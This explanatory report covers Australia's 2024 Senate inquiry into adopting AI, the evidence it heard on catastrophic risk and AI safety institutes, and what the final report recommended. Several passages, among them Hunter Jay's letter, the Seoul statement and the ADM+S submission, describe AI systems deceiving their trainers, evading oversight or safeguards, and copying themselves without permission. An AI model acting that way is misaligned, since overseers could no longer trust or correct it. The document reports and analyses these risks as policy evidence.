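# Evidence on catastrophic AI risk to Australia's Senate inquiry on adopting AI, and what came of it

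## The inquiry and Australia's existing commitments on advanced AI

In 2024 a committee of the Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, spent eight months inquiring into the country's adoption of artificial intelligence (AI). Its final report covers regulation, industry, work, automated decisions and the environment. Several submissions also warned that the most advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and said Australia needed a technical institute to test them. The committee reported on 26 November 2024. A year later the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, and in March 2026 it responded formally to the report.

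The government had already heard about these risks. Australia had signed an international declaration on advanced AI before the hearings opened, and it signed another during the first week. Ministers had also conceded in writing that Australian law did not deal adequately with the most capable models.

### A select committee and its powers

A select committee is a temporary body that the Senate creates by resolution for a single inquiry. According to *Senate Committees*, the Australian Senate's guide for the public, the resolution sets the committee's membership, terms of reference and powers, and the committee ceases to exist when it presents its final report. It can summon witnesses, demand documents and take evidence under oath, though committees usually invite people and seldom compel them. Its recommendations do not bind the government, and it cannot change the law, spend public money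 or direct a minister. Because it no longer exists after reporting, it also cannot call ministers back to ask what became of its advice. That work falls to the Senate's standing committees, which question ministers and officials about spending several times a year.

The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. The Australian Senate's *Members* list shows six voting seats. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party chaired the committee, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair; both represent New South Wales. Fatima Payman of Western Australia held Labor's other seat until 4 July 2024, when Lisa Darmanin of Victoria replaced her. The opposition members were James McGrath (Liberal National, Queensland) and Linda Reynolds (Liberal, Western Australia). David Pocock, an independent from the Australian Capital Territory, held the sixth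 seat. Varun Ghosh, a Labor senator from Western Australia, was a participating member, who could join in the work but not vote.

No party had a majority, and the government held two of the six votes. Chairs of Senate committees ordinarily have a casting vote when votes are tied. If that rule applied here, Labor needed one ally to carry a finding.

### Terms of reference and timeline

The Senate gave the committee seven matters to consider, which the Australian Senate's *Introduction and background* (2024), the opening chapter of the final report, sets out in full:

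- recent trends and opportunities in AI, particularly generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code);
- risks and harms from adopting AI, "including bias, discrimination and error";
- emerging international approaches to mitigating AI risks;
- ways of adopting AI that benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth;
- opportunities to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia;
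- threats to democracy and to trust in institutions from generative AI;
- the environmental impacts of AI.

The list does not mention catastrophic risk, but witnesses could raise it under two items. The item on risks and harms gives bias, discrimination and error only as examples, so it could also cover graver harms. The fit was slightly awkward, since the item concerns harms from *adopting* AI, and a dangerous model built overseas could injure Australians even if no one in Australia had adopted it. The item on international approaches was easier to use, because by March 2024 Britain and the United States were setting up institutes to test advanced models, and Australia had signed a declaration on the subject.

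The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of public hearings between 20 May and 11 September 2024, one in Sydney and the rest in Canberra. Its report was due on 19 September, but two days before the deadline the Senate extended the inquiry by almost ten weeks, to 26 November, so that the committee could consider how generative AI affected the United States election of 5 November. The committee published an interim report on AI and elections, with five recommendations, on 10 October 2024. (The final report misdates it to October 2023, five months before the committee existed.) After the United States election, the committee concluded that AI did not appear to have had a significant effect on it.

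### The vocabulary of advanced AI

People can use a general-purpose AI model for many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The most capable general-purpose models are called frontier AI models, which the committee defined as general-purpose systems "with capabilities that could severely threaten public safety and global security". Its examples were systems that someone could use to design chemical weapons, exploit weaknesses in safety-critical software or produce persuasive disinformation at scale, and systems that could evade human control.

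The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 defined frontier AI differently from the committee. Their definition mainly covered highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, so a new model qualifies by being among the best. To apply the committee's definition, somebody first has to find out what the model can do, which takes laboratories, staff and access to the model.

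Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or the breakdown of essential systems. AI could cause such harm through misuse, when people deliberately use it to do damage, for instance in a biological or cyber attack. It could also do so through loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Most of the committee's examples are forms of misuse, and only one, a system that evades human control, is an example of loss of control.

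An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced models, researches their safety and works with its counterparts abroad. Britain launched the first around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and witnesses before the committee had it in mind as a template. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the institute would "build public sector capability to conduct safety testing and research into AI safety". This describes a laboratory, without a regulator's power to license a model or keep one off the market.

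### What Australia signed at Bletchley and Seoul

On 1 November 2023 Australia joined 27 other countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, is short and mostly general, but it warns bluntly of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from frontier models. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and attributes part of the danger to the fact that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

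The signatories' promises were softer. They resolved to cooperate in identifying and understanding the risks of frontier AI, to act on them "as appropriate", and to support an international network of research on its safety. They also agreed to work on risk-based policies, including evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability and scientific research". The declaration does not mention safety institutes. The phrase about public sector capability is the closest it gets, and that follows an acknowledgement that national approaches may differ. *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, the second chapter of the Senate committee's final report, lists Australia's Bletchley commitments, relying on a submission from Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy organisation. The list omits the phrase about public sector capability, although it is the part of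 the declaration that bears most directly on the case for an institute.

According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group made up of Australia, nine other countries and the European Union met leading AI companies the next day, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to discuss testing new models. The Australian government later described the outcome as an agreement to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. It added that Britain and the United States were setting up institutes to support this work, but did not announce an Australian one.

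The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and its first day was also the committee's second day of hearings. Australia agreed to three documents there, which its Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a longer statement the following day.

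The Seoul Declaration does not oblige countries to build AI safety institutes, though an advocate could easily read it that way. In the fourth paragraph, the leaders support "existing and ongoing efforts" by participants "to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". This does not require a country with no such effort under way to begin one, and a country could choose a research programme or another relevant institution instead. The statement of intent is even looser. In it, the leaders commend the work of creating institutions, state a "shared ambition" to develop an international network, and list steps that cooperation "may include".

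The ministers were more specific about the risks than anyone had been at Bletchley. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or from one able or inclined to escape human oversight, whether by deception, by getting around safeguards or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluation of dangerous models, but only of models developed in their own jurisdictions, which required little of Australia because it imports its most capable models.

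None of these documents is a treaty. They use the verbs "resolve", "support", "intend" and "plan", set no penalties and provide no means of enforcement. In September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* called a Council of Europe convention of May 2024 the first legally binding international treaty on AI, human rights and the rule of law, which suggests that the Australian government did not consider these documents binding either. A witness could fairly tell the committee that Australia had acknowledged the risks of advanced AI more than once and in strong words, but would have overstated the commitments by saying that Australia was obliged to found an institute.

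After the Seoul summit, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced that Australia would join the international network of safety institutes, "with the Department coordinating activities across our AI ecosystem". A policy department would therefore be working alongside bodies that other countries had set up to test models.

### Domestic policy while the committee sat

The Australian government began consulting on AI rules in June 2023 and received more than 500 submissions. It responded in January 2024 with *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). The government's central admission is that the current regulatory framework "does not sufficiently address risks presented by AI", particularly high-risk applications in legitimate settings, and frontier models. It added that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm before it occurred.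 It also committed to supporting global action on AI risks, including "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI".

The government did less in response than this language might suggest. It said it would consider binding safeguards for AI in "legitimate, high-risk settings", a category that fits the use of AI by hospitals or employers better than its misuse by terrorists. For frontier and general-purpose models, it recognised "the need to consider specific obligations" and said it would work with other countries on testing, since companies can build foreign models into Australian products. Its immediate steps were a voluntary safety standard for business, work on voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group. The 2024–25 budget then provided A$39.9 million over five years for AI policy and capability. Of the budget's AI measures, the Australian Senate highlighted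 a permanent advisory body, the transfer of the National AI Centre (which promotes business use of AI) into the industry department, and money for that department's policy work, but no laboratory for testing frontier models.

The proposals paper came out on 5 September 2024, six days before the committee's last hearing. In it the department defined high-risk AI in two ways. One covers systems whose known or foreseeable uses could seriously affect people's rights, health or safety, their legal position, particular groups, or society at large. The other covers advanced general-purpose models, on the ground that nobody can foresee all their uses and that by the time a danger is visible it may be too late to prevent it. The department proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model, while asking whether a narrower test would be better, such as the amount of computation that went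 into training. The ten mandatory guardrails would require organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process;
2. identify and reduce risks through a risk management process;
3. protect their systems and govern the quality and origin of data;
4. test models and systems, and monitor them once in use;
5. make meaningful human oversight possible;
6. tell users about AI-enabled decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content;
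7. give affected people a way to challenge uses or outcomes;
8. share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. undergo assessments that certify compliance.

Most of this is general good practice, as useful for recruitment software as for a frontier model. The provision aimed most directly at frontier models is in the record-keeping guardrail, which would require anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities to disclose the training run to the government. Companies train nearly all such models abroad, so the provision's effect would depend on how far Australian law could reach. The department named "catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation" among its reasons for acting in advance. It was more guarded about loss of control, saying that the likelihood and severity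 were unclear because so little research existed.

The department offered three legal options. Parliament could adapt existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law that set common definitions and guardrails but left enforcement to existing regulators, or pass a new AI Act with its own system of monitoring and enforcement. Adapting existing laws would be familiar and would disrupt business least. But the department warned that it would be slow and would probably widen the gaps between sectors, and that regulators could impose duties before release only where their laws already allowed it. Those drawbacks are serious for frontier models, which do not belong to any one sector and whose developers are mostly not covered by Australian laws written for the businesses that use the technology.

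All three routes also left open who would assess compliance. The department thought that developers, third parties or government bodies might do it, and conceded that the choice could depend on who had the expertise. Consultation closed on 4 October, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), a notice from an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The government had not chosen a route when the committee reported seven weeks later.

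## Submissions and testimony on catastrophic risk

A group of witnesses told the committee that Australia needed a national AI safety institute with the expertise to test frontier models. They argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that Australians would be slow to adopt a technology they did not trust. Other witnesses thought Australians already worried too much about AI, or about the wrong things.

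### How misuse and loss of control could become catastrophic

Good Ancestors Policy, the charity that wrote Submission 105, was the leading advocate of an institute. In an earlier submission to a state inquiry, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), the charity gave its purpose as reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) and improving the long-term future. *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024), the charity's summary of its evidence to the Senate, identifies misuse and loss of control as key ways AI could become dangerous.

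The argument about misuse is that few of the people who might want to start an epidemic or shut down a power grid today know how to do it, and a model that supplied the missing expertise would increase the number who could try. Computer networks are especially exposed. Good Ancestors' *Cyber Security Legislative Package* pointed out to another parliamentary inquiry in October 2024 that defenders have to secure entire systems, whereas an attacker may need only one weakness.

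Hunter Jay, a software engineer who co-founded a fruit-picking robotics company, set out the argument about loss of control in Submission 211, a letter titled *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*. Jay (2024) warned that AI "could kill literally everybody on earth" before the senators campaigned for re-election in 2031. He accepted that the AI systems of the day posed no existential risk, but he was concerned about a later system that could outperform people at nearly every task, copy itself and improve without human help. Developers train models by reinforcing the behaviour they want, which works while they can judge that behaviour. A system able to deceive its trainers could earn the same rewards while pursuing something else, and it might be too capable to stop by the time anyone noticed.

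The predicted date is the weakest part of Jay's letter. He supported it with forecasts from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, who know the technology well but also profit from the belief that it is about to become very powerful. His argument does not depend on the date, though. If training cannot reliably control a system more capable than its trainers, the problem is the same whether that system arrives in 2031 or 2045, except that a later arrival allows more time for research.

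Good Ancestors relied on a more cautious premise, the Bletchley Declaration's warning that nobody fully understands what frontier models can do. A senator could accept this warning without believing that extinction was likely, and it is a fairly direct reason to ask for testing.

### The institute they proposed

Good Ancestors wanted the institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research on the safety of frontier models, and work with its counterparts abroad. In its evaluations, the institute would try to find out, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Research would be needed because the tests were immature. If a model fails to do something dangerous in a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to elicit it. International partnerships mattered particularly to Australia because it would depend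 on foreign companies and governments for early access to frontier models.

None of this would have let the institute block a model's release. The proposal was also narrower than the charity's previous one. *Safe and Responsible AI*, Good Ancestors' submission to the government's own consultation, had called for an Australian laboratory to "assess and build safe AI". The 2024 proposal kept only the assessment role.

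Jay's proposed institute would have developed methods of aligning AI with human intentions and assessed models and methods from elsewhere. It would also have worked internationally to prevent models that failed assessment from being released anywhere. This goes well beyond the work of a testing laboratory, because governments would have to agree on a standard and enforce it against their own companies.

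Jay and Good Ancestors chief executive Greg Sadler both wanted the new body kept separate from the National AI Centre, which promotes the use of AI. Jay saw a possible conflict of interest in asking one organisation both to encourage adoption and to look for reasons for caution. In evidence to senators, Sadler praised the centre but said its work on adoption competed with safety. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) quotes Sadler asking for an institute "on the UK model" that would deal specifically with the risks of next-generation models.

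### Screening synthetic DNA

Good Ancestors also suggested updating the rules in the Biosecurity Import Conditions system (BICON) to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, a change that did not need an institute. BICON is the federal government's database of conditions for importing plants, animals, biological material and other goods that could threaten Australia's biosecurity.

Laboratories order synthetic DNA online by sending a supplier the genetic sequence they want. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. When the software finds a match, a specialist examines it, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA before filling or refusing the order. Under an import condition, an Australian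 laboratory would presumably have to show that its supplier had taken these steps before the DNA could enter the country.

The existing safeguards on DNA synthesis are weak because they are voluntary. According to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a United States think tank, scientists published methods of rebuilding viruses from strands of DNA more than two decades ago, and synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2009 to adopt voluntary safeguards. A buyer with bad intentions can look for a company that has not joined the consortium.

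AI makes the gap more serious because it spreads knowledge. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. As expertise becomes easier to get, preventing an attack depends more on controlling the physical materials. AI can also help people design new proteins. In a review of the field, Wheeler, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, treats this as both a great opportunity for biotechnology and a biosecurity concern. A dangerous protein unlike anything on a supplier's list could pass a simple comparison, so the screening software would have to improve along with the design tools.

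An import condition would not cover DNA made in Australia, whether by a local company or on a laboratory's own machine. It also would not stop someone from building a pathogen in another country, and an epidemic that began there could still reach Australia, so much of the benefit would depend on other governments adopting similar rules. Still, this proposal depended less on forecasts about AI than anything else the advocates requested, because screening also works against attackers who don't use AI.

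### The experts' letter and other submissions

Submission 96 was a joint letter from Australians for AI Safety, signed by more than 40 Australian AI experts. The signatories argued, as quoted in the group's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024), that Australia had not yet positioned itself to learn from or contribute to global work on safety. They thought that learning from accidents, the usual way of making a technology safer, would be unacceptable for systems that might match or surpass human abilities. They asked the government to create an AI safety institute. A year earlier, the group had made a milder request in another letter, asking Australia to support more safety research in its universities and take longer-term risks into account in global agreements.

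The committee also listed three smaller submissions among those supporting a body that would evaluate AI models. They came from the Existential Risk Observatory (Submission 28), a Dutch organisation that campaigns on threats to human survival; Ready Research (Submission 48), an Australian research group; and Peter Slattery (Submission 18), who wrote as an individual.

The advocates were less independent of one another than their separate submissions suggest. Sadler ran the charity Good Ancestors and was also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, which the charity had helped to organise, according to Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025). Ready Research had worked on a University of Queensland opinion survey that Good Ancestors then cited in Submission 105. These connections do not weaken their arguments, and the experts who signed the letter spoke for themselves.

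Support for some kind of testing extended well beyond this group. The Australian Senate chapter on regulation records that Infosys, an information technology company, wanted a new field of algorithmic auditing to assure users that systems were safe and legal. The Kingston AI Group, a body of leading Australian AI researchers, wanted an audit body that would hold companies to what they said about their products. It argued that this was more realistic than regulating an industry based largely overseas. Both proposals would make sense even if AI never caused a catastrophe. They would also need different staff from tests for catastrophic risk, since checking claims about a recruitment tool takes different skills from checking whether a model can help design a weapon.

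### The hearing of 16 August 2024

Sadler gave evidence in Canberra on 16 August, at the committee's fifth public hearing. The main interest that day was in the technology industry, and *Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to front Senate AI inquiry* (Regan, 2024) listed the companies due to appear. Sadler shared his session with Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and had made its own submission (58).

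Pour warned that the next generation of models could pose "grave risks to public safety", and that the results could be catastrophic if the government failed to act. He also argued that an institute could help create an export industry. In its press release, Australians for AI Safety cited a report's estimate that the world market in AI assurance (checking that systems are safe) would be worth up to US$276 billion by the end of the decade. Pour knew the work at first hand, but his company stood to gain if the government paid for model testing.

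Lee Hickin, who led AI technology and policy for Microsoft in Asia, had spoken shortly before them. He described the institutes forming in other countries and told senators that there was "not just a need, but a value" in Australia being represented among them. He cited skills, investment and international standing, and did not mention catastrophe in the passages that the advocates quoted. His support was still useful because it came from a company whose products an institute might examine. Microsoft risked little by giving it, since the proposed institute could not have stopped the company from selling anything.

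In their press release, the advocates wrote that Australia had committed at Seoul to "create or expand AI safety institutes", but the declaration did not require this.

Senator Pocock was the most receptive member of the committee. He was worried that the industry minister, Ed Husic, had set up temporary expert groups but taken no steps towards a permanent institute. After hearing what Canada and Britain spent on their institutes, he said, "That seems very doable to me." He asked for written details of funding and structure, which Good Ancestors and Harmony supplied on 29 August, and he later recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre. Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists five sets of written answers from the two organisations. The other four dealt with workplace participation, deepfakes, how government should handle AI safety across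 portfolios, and how Canadian and European AI laws compare, so senators were evidently willing to use the two witnesses as general advisers on AI policy.

### The University of Queensland survey

The advocates relied heavily on a survey of public opinion. *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a briefing on the results, reports that the University of Queensland surveyed 1,141 adults online between 18 January and 5 February 2024. The researchers set quotas for gender, age and state, then used census data to weight the answers to represent the adult population. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund funded the survey. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members give high priority to existential risk.

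Respondents chose preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" from a list of options as the top priority for government action. Good Ancestors told the committee that requiring safety audits before a model's release came second. Eight in ten agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About one in three thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Noetel, Saeri and Graham, members of the research team, added in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (2024) that 86 per cent wanted a new government body for AI and two-thirds would support a six-month pause in development.

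Each successive document described the 80 per cent figure more loosely. The briefing refers to the risk of extinction, the article to "catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", and the press release about the August hearing only to AI risk. People can also agree that governments should try to prevent extinction while thinking it very unlikely, just as they insure their houses without expecting a fire.

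Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. A third of respondents saw a real prospect of extinction, yet more people supported developing AI (four in ten) than opposed it (three in ten). One reader of the briefing worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt. One of the researchers replied that most people are not good at judging small probabilities, and could not say whether the answers would have changed if the questions had spelled out the trade-offs of a safer policy. A follow-up survey of 933 Australians included some of those trade-offs. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported that 80 per cent would accept a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

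Surveys by other teams, with other funders, also support the general finding. The press release cited polling by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, in which more than half of Australians thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Canberra Daily's *ANU* reported on two later surveys by the Australian National University, with more than 12,000 responses in total, in which people ranked the weaponisation of AI as the country's most serious emerging threat.

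A government can learn from public concern what voters will support and expect of it, but not how dangerous a model is, because few respondents have any means of finding out. Experts are better informed, though they too are judging events with no track record. Noetel and colleagues cited three surveys in which most AI researchers gave at least a 5 per cent chance that superhuman AI would turn out extremely badly, and in the same passage called the idea of a global catastrophe or extinction "heavily contested". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds of questions. They placed dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics among the likely sources of the most severe harm in the next five years. Such ratings support the advocates more directly than the public survey does, but the committee did not have them in 2024.

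The survey also suggested that the public wanted a stronger body than the one Good Ancestors was asking for. The researchers compared the body respondents wanted to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which decides whether medicines may be sold in Australia. The proposed institute would have had no such power.

### Slow adoption and present harms

Several witnesses thought that talk of AI's dangers was doing damage. Simon Bush, chief executive of the Australian Information Industry Association, told the committee in May that Australia ranked second-last in the world for deploying AI. He partly blamed the government's long consultation on regulation, which he thought had fed "a fear and risk narrative". Dudley-Nicholson's *AI race being lost in climate of fear, inquiry told* also reported his complaint that none of the federal budget's AI money would go to industry. The association's *Submission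 to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was milder, supporting regulation of AI provided that the rules remained fit for purpose and encouraged innovation and productivity.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI Institute, said that the biggest risk Australia faced was "the risk of missing out", and contrasted Australia's spending on AI research with the billions that other governments were investing. But he also asked the government to consider a central AI regulator, so he was hardly an opponent of safety rules. Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist of the University of Adelaide's machine learning institute, was closer to Bush. He told the committee in July that a "focus on risk instead of opportunity" had made Australia slow to adopt AI and to gain from it, according to the University of Adelaide's *'AI is the technology of our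 time'* (2024). Science & Technology Australia's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI* (2024) cited modelling by the Kingston AI Group that put the potential gain at A$200 billion a year until 2030.

Van den Hengel proposed building a large language model in Australia and training it on Australian data. He argued that the country's opinion of AI would count for almost nothing until it became an active participant. In their letter, the experts made much the same complaint about safety research. Both sides wanted Australia to gain influence abroad, but they disagreed about whether to do so by building models or by testing them. Testing would probably cost much less, but it would not give Australia the kind of AI industry van den Hengel wanted.

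Sadler answered the charge of slowing adoption by saying that the government would fail in its economic ambitions "unless it can satisfy Australians that it's working to make AI safe". The government had already accepted part of this argument in its 2023 discussion paper, which attributed low adoption partly to low public trust. Bush could have cited the same sentence, since he believed the regulatory debate was making people nervous. They disagreed about whether official attention to risk frightens or reassures people, and neither gave the committee direct evidence on that.

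The follow-up survey offers mixed evidence on whether safeguards would lead more people to use AI. When Noetel asked what stopped people from using it, 57 per cent named privacy and 32 per cent named distrust of the companies that make it. Testing frontier models for their ability to help build weapons would not address privacy, the larger of these barriers. But nine in ten respondents said that safeguards such as mandatory safety testing and independent audits would increase their trust. However, people do not predict their own behaviour very reliably, and more trust might not lead to much more use.

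Other submissions accepted that AI was dangerous but objected to the emphasis on catastrophe. Digital Rights Watch, a charity that campaigns for privacy and other online rights, pointed to harms that had already happened, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. Its *Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) urged the committee not to be distracted by "longtermist hype, fearmongering and speculative fiction". The charity suspected that much of the excitement about AI, hopeful or fearful, served companies that wanted wide adoption and little regulation. It called for a federal Human Rights Act, a charter of digital rights and stronger privacy law. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, a union body, said the "potentially most alarming" prospect was the loss of thousands of jobs to automation, according to Parliament of Australia's *Impacts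 of AI on industry, business and workers*.

Suspicion of the companies is a stronger reason to doubt forecasts like those in Jay's letter than to oppose government testing of the companies' products, which would give the public information that the companies might prefer to withhold. The objection about attention is stronger, because a committee has limited time, a government has limited money, and harms with identifiable victims have a good claim to both. Still, some measures would help with both these harms and catastrophic ones. Digital Rights Watch suggested making AI providers declare the data behind their models, which would help outsiders look for bias and could also help them work out how a model acquired a dangerous ability.

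The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) took both kinds of harm seriously. In *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) wrote mostly about problems such as bias, privacy and digital exclusion. But they also listed the unexpected abilities of frontier models among the risks that researchers understood less well, noting that these abilities had surprised even experts and that some systems had given people deceptive answers. They also asked how to control systems that carry out long chains of tasks on their own. They recommended public investment in technical and social safety research, and closer engagement with the testing work under way in Britain and the United States. These measures would cover two of the three functions Good Ancestors had in mind, and Australia could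 begin on both without founding an institute.

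## What the final report did with the evidence

The committee accepted that frontier AI models could threaten public safety and recommended a law that would have covered them. It did not recommend an AI safety institute and gave no reason for leaving one out. Of the six voting senators, only David Pocock asked the government to fund one.

### Four paragraphs on catastrophic risk

The committee's chapter on regulation includes a section titled "Frontier AI models and catastrophic risks of AI", which is only four paragraphs long (2.36 to 2.39). The committee used it to define frontier models, describe the Bletchley Declaration and repeat Good Ancestors' list of what Australia promised by signing it. It quoted no testimony there and did not discuss how likely a catastrophe was or how one might happen. Privacy and data security take up fourteen paragraphs of the same chapter, ten of them about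 how Amazon, Google and Meta answered, or avoided, the senators' questions.

Several omissions weakened the case for an institute. The chapter does not mention the Seoul Declaration, in which Australia had expressed support for work on safety institutes. Its list of Bletchley commitments omits public sector capability and refers to "tools for safety research" where the declaration has tools for safety testing. In paragraph 2.149, the committee cited the University of Queensland survey and reported the public's second priority, audits before release, but not the first, preventing catastrophe. Neither the chapter nor the recommendations mention Good Ancestors' proposal to screen imported synthetic DNA.

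The vocabulary of the Senate's full report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), also made the evidence easier to misread. At the start of the chapter, the committee quotes the Law Council of Australia on "existential risks", but the Law Council meant concerns about "what it means to be human", not the extinction that Hunter Jay had warned of. A senator who knew the subject only from the report could easily have taken loss of control for science fiction. Its opening chapter explains artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like abilities across many fields) partly by reference to the films *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

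### One sentence on an institute

The calls for an institute appear in paragraph 2.152, at the end of a passage on auditing. After describing the Kingston AI Group's proposal for an audit body, the committee notes in one sentence that other participants supported "a body tasked with oversight of AI, such as an AI safety institute", whose functions would include evaluating models. The sentence does not name them, but footnote 121 cites Greg Sadler's testimony, and footnote 122 lists Australians for AI Safety, Ready Research, Infosys, the Existential Risk Observatory, Peter Slattery and ADM+S.

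This sentence is imprecise about what the witnesses wanted. It groups Infosys's algorithmic auditing with tests for catastrophic risk, and "oversight" suggests a regulator, but Good Ancestors had asked for a technical body.

The same chapter surveys AI policy in seven overseas jurisdictions. Its entry for Britain covers a national strategy, a white paper, a planned bill and a cluster of supercomputers for researchers, but leaves out the AI Safety Institute that Sadler had offered as a model. The entry for the United States leaves out that country's institute too, so the survey never mentions that either government had a body testing frontier models.

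In its concluding remarks, the committee discusses transparency, risk-based regulation and the risks of AI, but does not return to auditing or the institute, so it neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. The senators may have thought a new law would make an institute unnecessary, or they may have failed to agree on the spending, but they gave neither reason in the chapter.

### What the committee accepted

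The committee gives its own view of frontier risk in paragraph 2.157. It mentions improper uses of AI such as social scoring and facial recognition databases, then accepts that some abilities of frontier models could "pose severe threats" to the public and to global security, and gives the design of chemical weapons as an example. It concludes that preventing the use of AI for "problematic and catastrophic purposes" is a key consideration for regulation.

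The cross-party committee conceded that catastrophic misuse is among the problems AI law should address, and did not dismiss it as speculation or a distraction from present harms. But its conclusion covers only what people might use AI for, even though its definition of frontier models had included systems that evade human control. A rule about users' purposes does not address a system that acts against its operators' intentions.

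### The thirteen recommendations

The full list in the Australian Senate's *Final report* (2024) has nothing on an institute, frontier models by name or safety research.

| Recommendations | What the committee asked the government to do |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Pass a dedicated AI law, define high-risk AI by principles and examples, and include general-purpose models among the examples |
| 4 | Increase support for Australia's own AI capability |
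| 5–7 | Treat AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk, apply health and safety law to AI at work, and consult workers and employers |
| 8–10 | Consult creative workers, make developers disclose and pay for copyrighted training material, and consider payment for AI output based on it |
| 11–12 | Give people a right to information about automated decisions, and set up a legal framework and a monitoring body for those made by government |
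| 13 | Coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure |

The committee was willing to recommend a new public body, since Recommendation 12 includes one. That body would monitor automated decisions in government services, as the royal commission into Robodebt had proposed. (Robodebt was an automated scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients.)

Recommendation 4 might have covered an institute. The report's third chapter, *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, quotes the national science agency, CSIRO, which counted the ability to manage and regulate AI models as part of sovereign capability and listed testing systems among the ways a government could build it. However, the committee's own reasons for the recommendation concern computing facilities, public datasets, workforce skills and commercial advantage.

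The committee cited an estimate of nearly A$1 billion to build a national language model on the scale of OpenAI's, and about A$100 million to adapt an existing model. It then advised the government not to back a general-purpose model of its own. The chapters on regulation and industry contain no cost estimate for an institute, although Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence had supplied funding details in August at Pocock's request.

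### A law that would have covered frontier models

In Recommendation 1, the committee called for dedicated legislation across the whole economy, the most ambitious of the government's three legal options. It thought that amending existing laws one by one would produce inconsistent rules, leave gaps and require frequent revision as the technology changed. It also saw merit in a framework law, but preferred a single Act for its coverage and coordination. It accepted that such an Act might duplicate some existing rules.

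In Recommendation 2, the committee called for the Act to define high-risk AI by general principles, supported by a non-exhaustive list of examples. It chose this approach because a fixed list would soon go out of date, and principles alone would leave businesses unsure whether the law applied to them. The Law Council and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, had both supported it.

Recommendation 3 matters most for frontier models. It would explicitly add general-purpose models, such as large language models, to the list, so the law would cover frontier models without anyone first having to prove them dangerous. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had proposed principles under which organisations would assess their own systems, weighing the severity of possible harms against their likelihood. Listing the models would remove a developer's discretion to decide that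 a catastrophe was too improbable to count.

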